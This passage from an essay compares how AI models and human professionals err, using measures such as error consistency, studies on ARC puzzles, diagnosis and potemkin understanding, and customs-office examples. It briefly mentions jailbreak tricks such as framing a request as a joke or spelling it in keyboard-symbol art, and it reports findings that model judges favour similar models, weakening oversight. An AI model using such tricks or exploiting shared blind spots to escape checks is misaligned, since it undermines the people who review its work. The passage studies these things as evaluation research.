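| Do they give the same wrong answers? | Share of the items both fail on which they give the same answer | The answers themselves |
| Do they find the same items hard? | Correlation between the model's pass rate and the experts' pass rate on each item | Several runs and several experts per item |
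| Do they show the same signs of doubt? | How well stated confidence or flagged doubts separate right answers from wrong ones | Confidence ratings or logs |

A model and a clerk can fail on the same item and still make different errors. Suppose both misclassify the gift set with the electric frother. If the clerk chose ceramic tableware and the model chose toys, they gave different wrong answers. If 18 of 20 other clerks classified the set correctly but the model did so in only one of its eight runs, the item is easy for clerks and hard for the model, even though this clerk got it wrong too. And if only the clerk attached a note asking a colleague to check the code, they also differ in whether they expressed doubt.

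### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. It ignores which answer each solver gave and uses only whether the answer was right. Two solvers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they should agree on a proportion

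c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the items. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, the same formula that measures agreement between coders, with c as the chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c).

Suppose a model and a specialist each get 80 of 100 customs files right. If their errors were independent, they would on average both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the files (0.8² + 0.2²). Their actual agreement depends on how many files they both get wrong.

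| Files both fail | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.06 |
| 16 | 92% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

Agreement on 70% of files is weak evidence of similarity because it is only one more shared failure than chance predicts. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains the κ scale using two equally accurate solvers. A κ of 0.75 is what we would expect if one solver copied the other's result on 75% of the items and worked independently on the rest.

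A variant by Shashwat Goel and colleagues compares the answers themselves. It works better for tasks with a fixed list of answers, such as assigning tariff codes, than for tasks that produce reports or spreadsheets.

When two solvers' accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1. In the earlier example, specialists passed 72% of the held-out tasks and the model passed 36%. Even if the specialists passed every task that the model passed, κ would be only 0.36. Accountants new to the work passed 45%, so κ between them and the model could reach 0.81, which makes them a better comparison group for this measure. If only one solver gets everything right, κ is 0, and if both do, it is undefined.

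### Experts as the yardstick

Two good clerks do not make errors on exactly the same files, so a model's errors can resemble a clerk's even when the κ between them is below 1. The natural baseline is the κ between two experts.

Geirhos and colleagues tested ten people and several networks on recognising 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network, so people's errors had a good deal in common that the network did not share. Without the figure for two people, the low κ between people and the network could have meant that people's errors on such images were mostly random. A second network, designed to resemble the brain's visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

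Newer vision models may make errors more like people's. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily distorted images, reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45, although its images differ from the earlier ones. Differences in accuracy can also explain part of any gap. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have similar accuracies, so their κ can go higher than the κ between a person and a much weaker or stronger model.

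Two solvers can have a κ above zero without working in the same way, because some items are harder for everyone. Suppose each solver gets 95% of the easy files right and 65% of the hard ones, and half the files are easy. Even if their errors are independent within each half, κ over the whole set is 0.14. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gives the same warning about language models whose errors cluster on the same items.

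In office work, a κ of zero does not show that two solvers use different strategies, although Geirhos and colleagues argue that it does. Two clerks who follow the same procedure and occasionally mistype a code would also have a κ near zero. A tester should therefore measure how consistent each solver is with itself. For a model, this takes only a second run, but an expert would have to repeat some files months later or work on close equivalents.

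Error consistency is also very noisy when errors are rare. If a model and an expert each fail 10 of 200 files, one shared failure gives a κ of 0.05, and three shared failures give 0.26. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 items per solver, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. They calculate the interval with a bootstrap. In a professional test, the bootstrap should sample whole task families first, as METR's did.

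In a reanalysis of a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with people, the gap between people and models remained. The ranking of the models was not reliable, because every model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it.

Few professional tests can include a thousand tasks per expert. Testers could calculate κ over individual rubric criteria instead, but one early mistake can cause failures on a dozen criteria at once, so the extra data add less information than the same number of independent results would.

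### Similar mistakes on ARC puzzles

The most detailed evidence that people and models make similar mistakes comes from the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the rule behind each wrong answer. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer fits a simpler rule, that the rightmost shape should be red, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

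To find such rules automatically, the researchers gave a language model the wrong answer and a program that solves the puzzle, and asked it to change up to eight lines of the program. They ran each edited program and kept it if it reproduced the wrong answer. This worked for 49% of people's wrong attempts, and for 52% to 63% of wrong attempts by two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

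The wrong rules were usually too simple. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, programs that reproduced people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. The editing method tends to shorten programs, but when the researchers applied it to correct answers, the programs shrank by only 5.2%. Programs that reproduced the models' errors also tended to be shorter, most strongly in the weakest configuration. Many of the wrong rules fitted only some of the examples. These rules accounted for 21% of people's reconstructed errors and 20% to 40% of the models'.

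A language model then sorted the programs into seven kinds of error. The most common was using the wrong feature, such as position instead of frequency.

| Solver | Accuracy | Share of errors that used the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 61.6% |
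| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 63.7% |

Small differences in the last column mean little. The models' figures come from 56 puzzles on which every solver made errors, while the figure for people covers many more puzzles. On test errors whose category the researchers knew, the whole procedure gave the right label only 65% to 76% of the time.

They also trained classifiers to tell people's errors from models' errors, using the operations that each wrong program added or removed. Given a human error and a model error from the same puzzle, the classifiers identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 68% to 77% for the two model configurations less accurate than people, and 57% to 63% for the two more accurate ones, which was not reliably better than guessing. Stronger models may make more human-like errors, but they also made fewer errors, so the classifiers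 had less to learn from.

The models' errors differed from people's in small ways. Models inserted arithmetic into a rule in 10% to 16% of their errors, compared with about 5% for people. People more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

Yet people and models failed on largely different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. Correlating the success rates of two separate groups of people would show how much of this gap comes from noise in the human data. Even so, the gap is a good reason to measure which tasks a model fails separately from the kinds of error it makes. For example, a model could misread a lease in a way lawyers would recognise, but on a lease they would find easy.

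LeGris and colleagues excluded probable mis-clicks, blank answers and copied grids, which together made up about 16% of people's distinct wrong answers. That was sensible for a study of reasoning, but slips might be among the errors that differ most between a person and a model. The method also left about half of the remaining errors unexplained.

The participants were non-experts recruited online, and the puzzles require no professional knowledge, so the study doesn't show whether a model would misclassify goods the way a customs specialist does. The method can still be used to test professional tasks where the correct procedure can be written as a program, such as calculating tax.

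### Similar mistakes in everyday reasoning

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about ordinary situations. In one, soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The intended answer is that the soup gets colder, but both people and models often chose "warmer".

Details that should not matter had large effects on people's answers. 79% of participants said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Some of these answers may not be errors, because a reader could reasonably assume that anyone who turns on a stove next to a pot of stew means to heat it.

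The model that best matched people was gemma-4-12b, a small open model that got 61% of the questions right, compared with 71% for people. The questions fell into 22 conditions, and in 15 of them the model's answers correlated with individual participants' answers as strongly as participants' answers did with one another. A typical model would match people less closely.

In a second group, participants who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later in the session, so people's errors were not just lapses of attention.

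The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, partly by avoiding mistakes that people often made. A finding that models make human-like mistakes may therefore not hold as models improve. It is also weak evidence about experts, whose training is meant to remove some of these mistakes. For example, a customs specialist has learned to ignore product details that don't affect the product's code.

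### Failures on items that people find easy

The best-known evidence that a model's errors differ from an expert's is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and graded each item's difficulty by human standards. Larger and more heavily trained models got more right overall but still failed on some easy items. These models also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models had avoided.

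Those models are now obsolete, and later results are mixed. The weak correlations on ARC puzzles come from much newer models, so the puzzles that are hard for models still differ from those that are hard for people. In the everyday-reasoning study, largely the same conditions were hard for gemma-4-12b and for people, with a correlation of 0.89. That correlation is between averages over groups of questions, which can hide differences on single questions. *CogBattery* (2026), which gives models the tasks of psychology experiments, warns that a model can respond to a change of conditions in the same direction as people and still make different errors.

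Human completion time was a good but imperfect predictor of how hard METR's software tasks were for models. So models don't fail at random, contrary to the popular view. But a model that passes the hard files may still fail easy ones, so a test should include both.

Go provides a more extreme case. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by capturing a large ring of stones that KataGo did not recognise as in danger. It otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it easily. A year later, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including training on such attacks. Newly trained attackers beat all three, usually with a version of the same attack.

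This weakness did not show up in KataGo's ordinary games, so comparing its errors with a professional's on ordinary positions would have missed it. The attackers had to play a great deal against the program to find it. An importer who wants a lower duty rate might also search for weaknesses in a customs model. For work with such adversaries, testers should pay people to look for failures as well as measure error consistency on a fixed set of files.

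### Comparisons with qualified professionals

Studies that include qualified people often report only accuracy. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models on 50 difficult scans. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. Stronger models have since replaced all five.

These scores can't show whether GPT-5 failed on the same scans as the professionals. Even case-by-case results would be of little use for comparing GPT-5 with the radiologists, because at accuracies of 30% and 83%, κ could not exceed about 0.16. Between GPT-5 and the trainees, it could reach about 0.69. The pattern of difficulty was roughly similar for GPT-5 and the radiologists, since both did best on MRI scans, then X-rays, then CT scans. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was almost as accurate as GPT-5, did worst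 on X-rays. Signs of doubt can't be compared either, because the models were instructed to give a one-line diagnosis with no statement of uncertainty.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared errors case by case. The study used 2,133 written cases, 40,762 diagnoses by physicians, and five models from 2023 and 2024. A physician or model succeeded on a case if their list of up to five diagnoses included the correct one. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases and the models in 34% to 54%. When a model missed the diagnosis, an individual physician found it 30% to 38% of the time.

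The researchers are right that people and models make different kinds of errors, in the sense that each often catches what the other misses. But physicians and models failed together more often than chance predicts. If their errors were independent, physicians would have caught 51% of the models' misses, the same share as they got right overall. The published ranges instead imply a κ of about 0.3 for both the best and the worst model. Some of that overlap must come from cases that are hard for everyone. Whether 0.3 is low depends on the κ between two physicians on the same cases.

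The comparison is not quite even, because the models had to list five diagnoses while a physician could stop at one. Physicians may have missed some diagnoses because they gave shorter lists rather than because they lacked knowledge.

The models' and experts' errors overlapped less in a study of research ideas. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two fine-tuned models, working together, with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research.

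| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models right | 24 | 32 |
| Models wrong | 13 | 20 |

The errors look unrelated rather than opposite, although the paper describes them as largely disjoint. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 19 pitches, and both were wrong on 20. κ is about 0.03, with a margin of roughly 0.2 either way because there are so few pitches. The result tells us little about how a model on unfamiliar work compares with a single professional, because these models were trained for this very judgement and a majority vote has fewer random slips than any one expert.

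Solvers with similar accuracy can also give different wrong answers. In *Edustories* (2026), education experts and models read accounts of classroom problems and predicted how they turned out. The best model, Qwen-3-30B, was right 58.0% of the time, within the experts' range of 57.3% to 64.2%. When the experts were wrong, they typically predicted short-term success in a case that had ended in failure. The model mostly confused short-term with long-term success.

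The kinds of error can also change quickly from one generation of models to the next. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* classified 928 wrong diagnoses of patients with stomach and bowel symptoms by cause. Missing knowledge explained 19% of GPT-3.5's errors and 32% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's, but 4% of GPT-4o's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The stronger models' errors mostly came from ignoring or misreading important clues. A tester who found in 2023 that models lacked physicians' knowledge would have needed to check again a year later.

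These comparisons cover medicine, teaching and research, so their results may not extend to law or accounting. None of them separates familiar steps from novel ones. A professional test could do so by calculating κ separately for the changed files and their twins. If a model and a clerk fail on the same twins but on different changed files, their errors diverge when the work is new. The tester would have to check that the difference in κ did not simply come from a fall in accuracy, which also limits κ.

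### Signs of doubt

Testers can measure how well a solver's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A solver whose confidence is uninformative scores 50%, and a perfect score is 100%. Testers can calculate this for a model and for experts on the same files, even if one group is generally more confident than the other.

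*CogBattery* found that models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. When models could bet on their answers, most always chose the same wager. But the probabilities that the models assigned to their own output did about as well as people's confidence, so they contained useful information about doubt that the models' stated confidence did not. A customer may not have access to those probabilities, and they are harder to interpret for a 20-page report than for a one-word answer.

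A buyer should not treat a model's agreement with itself as evidence of reliability. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models by having each produce something, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judge whether its own output was valid. Models that agreed with themselves more often were also more prone to repeat clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This result compares models with each other, so it doesn't show that a particular answer is more likely to be wrong when the model judges it valid.

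In office work, doubt usually appears as a note, a question or a request for review. Testers can count how often each solver flags the files it got right and the files it got wrong. Suppose a specialist and a model each get 20 of 100 files wrong, and each flags 10% of the files it got right. If the specialist also flags 60% of its wrong files and the model flags only 15%, the specialist leaves 8 errors unflagged and the model leaves 17. The two could differ this way even with a κ of 1.

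## Why the difference matters

The kind of error matters as well as the number, for four reasons. Someone else has to find the errors that a solver doesn't flag. An exam designed for people may not be a valid test of a model, and people may misjudge what a model can do. Copies of one model may also all fail together.

### Exams designed for people

An examiner can't ask a trainee clerk to classify every possible gift set, but a few questions are usually enough, because people misunderstand a rule in only a few ways. Suppose trainees who get the main-item rule wrong always choose the most expensive item or the heaviest one. One question about a set whose main item is neither will then separate those who know the rule from those who don't.

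Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a formal condition. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant example or definition as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct one. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold, and L the set that language models might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which

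if f is in H and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Any person who misunderstands the concept will get at least one of the questions wrong. If a model answers them all correctly but still misunderstands the concept, it has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades.

A human exam is a valid test of a model if any misunderstanding the model might have is one that humans also have. It fails if the model can misinterpret a rule and still answer every exam question correctly. For example, a model might apply the main-item rule correctly except when the set includes a book. Examiners wouldn't think to test for this because no trainee would make that mistake.

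Even then, a model that gets 95% on one sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another, as with a random split. But we can't infer from this that it will do well at other work involving the same concept.

To find out whether models have such gaps, the researchers asked seven of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether each model could classify, generate and edit examples of the concepts it had defined correctly.

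| Task | Reported failure rate | Range across models | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 55% | 47–66% | about 28% |
| Generating | 40% | 23–62% | 40% |
| Editing | 40% | 29–52% | 40% |

The first reported rate is double the share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would give a rate of 100%. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

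A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions without being able to use them. If so, a definition is not a keystone for people either, and the experiment only shows that asking for definitions is a poor exam. The obvious check is to give people the same tasks, but the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues offer only examples of failures that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly. (The post halves all three failure rates, although the researchers had doubled only the one for classifying.)

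The researchers also tried a stricter exam, which required the definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. However, the researchers credited a model with understanding only if it answered ten more questions correctly, and a model with a 90% chance of getting each one right would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

The formal condition also assumes that a solver has one stable interpretation, which is doubtful for some models. In a test where models produced an example or non-example of a concept and later classified it, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. GPT-4o's errors may therefore come partly from inconsistency rather than from a strange but stable rule.

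In a second test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers. Their grades were wrong about 31% of the time. This figure can miss misunderstandings because a model may approve its own wrong answers, so Mancoridis and colleagues call it a lower bound. It also includes random slips, however, so it isn't strictly a lower bound. The reasoning model o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, at 33% against 23%. Nobody has explained why o3-mini was so inconsistent here when it was so consistent on the other test.

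All these models are now out of date, but tests of newer ones have found similar gaps on other tasks. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test with an invented law of exponential decay. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made five attempts each, and none of the 15 attempts passed the whole test. Typically, a model named the new law correctly and then calculated with a relation from ordinary physics. This error isn't obviously inhuman, since a clerk who can recite the new ruling on gift sets but still chooses ceramic tableware makes the same kind of mistake.

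Some of these gaps also shrink with better prompts or further training. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what someone knows or believes with how well they apply that knowledge. The gap varied widely between models and tasks, and these methods removed part of it. If a model succeeds after a better prompt, it already had at least some of the ability.

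The safest way to build a professional test is to test the work itself. A model that states the gift-set ruling correctly should also have to classify twenty boxes, and so should the clerks in the expert baseline.

### Guessing what a model can do

Managers delegate most work without a formal test. A manager who has seen a clerk value a complicated shipment assumes that the clerk can add up an invoice, which is a safe assumption about people.

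*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example of how such assumptions can make a better model perform worse. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees B solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three kinds of question, and if there are equally many of each, B will get a third of them wrong. A user who trusts A only with arithmetic will see no errors.

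The researchers collected 18,972 judgements to study how people make these inferences. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's estimates. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would do so. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT ranked the first higher 81% of the time.

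The researchers then compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the actual results of eight models. If b is the believed chance of a correct answer, and y is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, each judgement scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

The weight α reflects how harmful errors are. A value of 1 suits a user who delegates whenever success seems more than 50% likely, and 99 suits one who requires 99%. The table gives average scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, where higher means more accurate beliefs.

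| Model | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the lower threshold and the worst at the higher one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when errors have serious consequences. The evidence for this comparison is weak. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 means people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with 61% for the much weaker Alpaca. With 500 sampled pairs of questions, that difference could be noise. Also, a user who is 62% confident wouldn't delegate if the threshold were 99%.

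The study is evidence that people who have seen one answer can't tell where any of these models will fail, but it doesn't show that they were judging the models by rules they had learned about people. The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux tested that idea more directly. In their experiments, people expected tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too, so they read too much into AI's failures on easy tasks and its successes on hard ones.

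Specialists can also be wrong about which errors a model will make. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on definitions from an international standard. The researchers expected the models to accept nearly all the correct definitions, which were probably in the training data, and to miss subtle falsifications, such as the removal of "of a neural network" from a definition of a hyperparameter. Instead, the models were much better at spotting falsified definitions than at accepting correct ones, and most of them tended to look for faults or even invent them. Asking whether a definition is correct may invite criticism, so people might show some of this bias too.

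A customs office with records of how a model classified 2,000 shipments can judge the model's skill from those records instead of inferring it from how well the model writes letters. Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalisations about models to change as they learn more about them. But the office has no such record for a ruling issued yesterday, so it has to guess whether the model will apply it correctly. A held-out test with novel steps can inform that guess.

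### Checks built for human mistakes

Offices rely on reviewers to catch errors. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) point out that many safety procedures target human weaknesses. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff count instruments after surgery because people sometimes leave them inside patients. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI needs new checks because its mistakes are stranger than human ones.

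A model that makes fewer errors than a human expert could still leave more of them uncorrected if reviewers are less likely to catch its kinds of error. Suppose reviewers in a customs office catch 80% of familiar errors, such as swapped digits, but only 30% of unfamiliar ones. A clerk makes an error on 10% of files, and all of these errors are familiar. A model makes an error on 5% of files, and 70% of its errors are unfamiliar. After review, errors would remain in 2% of the clerk's files and 2.75% of the model's.

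| Share of all files | Clerk | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors | 10% | 1.5% |
| Unfamiliar errors | 0% | 3.5% |
| Familiar errors that reviewers miss | 2% | 0.3% |
| Unfamiliar errors that reviewers miss | 0% | 2.45% |
| All errors that reviewers miss | 2% | 2.75% |

The model makes half as many errors, but more of them get past the reviewers. If e is the error rate and u is the share of errors that are unfamiliar, the rate after review is

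e × (0.2(1 − u) + 0.7u).

The office could match the clerk's 2% error rate after review in three ways. It could find a model with the same mix of errors but an error rate of about 3.6% before review, find one with the current model's error rate but with only 40% of its errors unfamiliar, or train its reviewers to catch about 51% of the unfamiliar errors instead of 30%.

The weak point of this case is the 30%. An error that no person would make may be easy to spot because it is so odd, as when a chatbot suggests putting glue on pizza. Reviewers also learn, so after a month of checking a model's work they may know that it confuses currency units. Schneier and Sanders argue from examples and give no catch rates, so we can't tell from their essay how large the effect is.

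An office can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in ordinary files. It could plant 50 typical clerk's errors and 50 that the model has really made, then count how many of each the reviewers find. DAYJOB's overstated share price would be a good error to include, because a reviewer who compares each price with its source might accept it, while one who checks whether a $26 million position is plausible probably wouldn't.

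Schneier and Sanders also suggest asking a model the same question many times in different words and combining the answers, which would irritate a person. This helps with random errors, but not when the model misapplies a routine, because it then gives the same wrong answer in every run.

Some AI mistakes resemble human ones. Small changes in wording affect models' answers, just as they affect people's answers in opinion polls. Some tricks that get models to break their rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, also work on people, though others, such as spelling out a forbidden question in pictures made of keyboard symbols, would not. Ordinary checks should work for the human-like mistakes, so an office needs to know what proportion of a model's mistakes are of that kind.

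### One error in many offices

Suppose fifty customs offices receive the new ruling on gift sets. If each relies on a different clerk, and each clerk has an independent 10% chance of misapplying the ruling, about five offices will get it wrong. Now suppose all fifty use the same model, which has a 5% chance of misapplying the ruling in the same way everywhere. The average falls to 2.5 offices, but there is a 95% chance that none get it wrong and a 5% chance that all fifty do.

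The shared error is also harder to discover, because when all fifty offices use the wrong code, they all charge the same duty. If only five of them used it, an importer might notice that two ports charged different duties on the same tea set.

Using several models would help if they failed on different files. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

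In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend using their variant of error consistency, which compares models' answers and the probabilities they assign to each option. Two models that are almost evenly split between the same two answers therefore count as similar even if their first choices differ. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

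People also choose tempting wrong answers, and neither study measured how often two people choose the same one. The results therefore show that a second model is a less independent check than it seems, but they don't show that two models share more errors than two clerks do.

A majority vote can fail when models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

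The paper adds that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. That doesn't follow, because if each question has four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that leading models fail in different ways. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests whether models can work out the laws of invented worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 seemed weaker at reasoning and at monitoring its own work, while GPT-5.5 more often stuck to what it already knew and overlooked the right kind of law. The comparison rests on only 50 failed runs, about 30 of them by Claude. Claude drew the wrong inference from the data in ten runs and GPT-5.5 in five, but these are similar shares of their failures, about a third and a quarter.

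Shared errors also affect tests that use models as judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Choosing a judge from another developer is therefore not enough to remove this bias.

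Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on job applicants. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, and good human recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has little chance of an interview elsewhere.

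But human errors can be correlated too. If the national customs school teaches the gift-set ruling wrongly, all fifty clerks will misapply it. And a manager who finds a model's error can correct it in every office the same day by adding one line to the harness, whereas clerks need retraining one by one. Sharing a model makes large failures more likely but quicker to correct, so it is more dangerous where errors stay hidden for months or can't be undone.

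### When only the rate and cost matter

An importer with the wrong tariff code pays the same penalty whether or not a human would have made the same kind of error. On this view, the office should ignore the kind of error and compare costs. If each missed error in the reviewers' example costs €200, the clerk's errors cost €4 per file and the model's cost €5.50. The office should then use the model if it saves more than €1.50 per file in wages.

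This calculation is sound because it uses the error rate after review, which already reflects that more of the model's errors get past reviewers because they are strange. An office that compared the raw rates of 10% and 5% would miss this effect. The average cost per error also has to be accurate, because a valuation that is wrong by a factor of a hundred can cost far more than a clerk's typing error, even though each counts as one error.

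People need to know which of a model's outputs to trust. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that anyone who tries to separate the reliable ones from the rest without mentioning understanding will end up using the same concept under another name. That may be true, but an office can keep separate error rates for footwear, machinery and gift sets without taking a position on it. The office has difficulty with kinds of file it has never scored, because it has no error rate for them.

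### A model as a second opinion

Different errors can also be an advantage. If a clerk errs on 10% of files and a model on 5%, and their errors are independent, both err on only 0.5% of files. If the model made only mistakes that the clerk also made, both would err on 5%.

The office gets this benefit only if someone can tell who is right when they disagree. Exactly one of them is wrong on 14% of files. If a senior clerk decides those cases and is right 90% of the time, another 1.4% of files end up with the wrong code, bringing the total to 1.9%. Ordinary review of the clerk's work leaves 2% of files wrong, which is almost the same, but the senior clerk reads far fewer files than the reviewers did.

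The errors also have to be close to independent. The comparison of physicians and models on written cases implies an error consistency of about 0.3. At that level, the clerk and the model would both fail on 2.6% of files, which is five times as many as if their errors were independent, but still fewer than either would get wrong alone. In that comparison, mixed groups of people and models were the most accurate.

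Goel and colleagues found a similar benefit between models. When they trained larger models on smaller models' answers, the larger models improved more if the two had made different mistakes before training. They also looked at questions that the smaller model had answered correctly but the larger model still got wrong after training on the true answers. When trained on the smaller model's answers instead, the larger model got 42% of these questions right, apparently because it had learned something from the smaller model that it previously lacked.

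A model that makes strange errors, unlike those a clerk would make, can be worse as a replacement for the clerk but more useful alongside one. If the model replaces the clerk, reviewers may not recognise these errors. When the clerk and the model do the same task independently, the office can compare their answers, and a strange error shows up as a disagreement.

### What a strange error proves

One strange error doesn't prove that a model's successes were shallow. The Go program KataGo can misjudge large rings of stones, but that is no reason to expect it to lose its next ordinary game. Similarly, errors that look human may show only where the model learned them. A model that had copied thousands of forum posts by confused importers would repeat the importers' misunderstandings.

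Some philosophers allow that an ability can be real but uneven. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes that neural networks often have a "fractured understanding", which is genuine but fragmented and seldom fully general. It covers neural networks in general and leaves language models for separate treatment. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "motley mix of mechanisms" inside language models, in place of the simple rules that people prefer, and argues that this need not mean the models lack understanding. If these accounts are right, one failure is weak evidence about a model's other abilities, because its successes may come from a different mechanism.

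One success is also weak evidence that a model will succeed on similar tasks. A model with a single general rule for gift sets will probably apply it to the next box, but a model with a dozen partial rules may have one that covers tea sets and none that covers fishing tackle. Those partial rules could count as understanding, but the model would still need more testing than a person would.

Correct answers can also be informative if the tester looks at how the model reached them. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that models gave for visual puzzles. When models received the puzzles as text, about 30% of the rules that worked were not the intended ones. In puzzles about objects stacked in three dimensions, for example, models relied on features such as density. These rules gave correct answers in the test but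 might fail on new puzzles. In a customs test, the written justification can show how the model reached its answer, once the tester has checked it against altered files.

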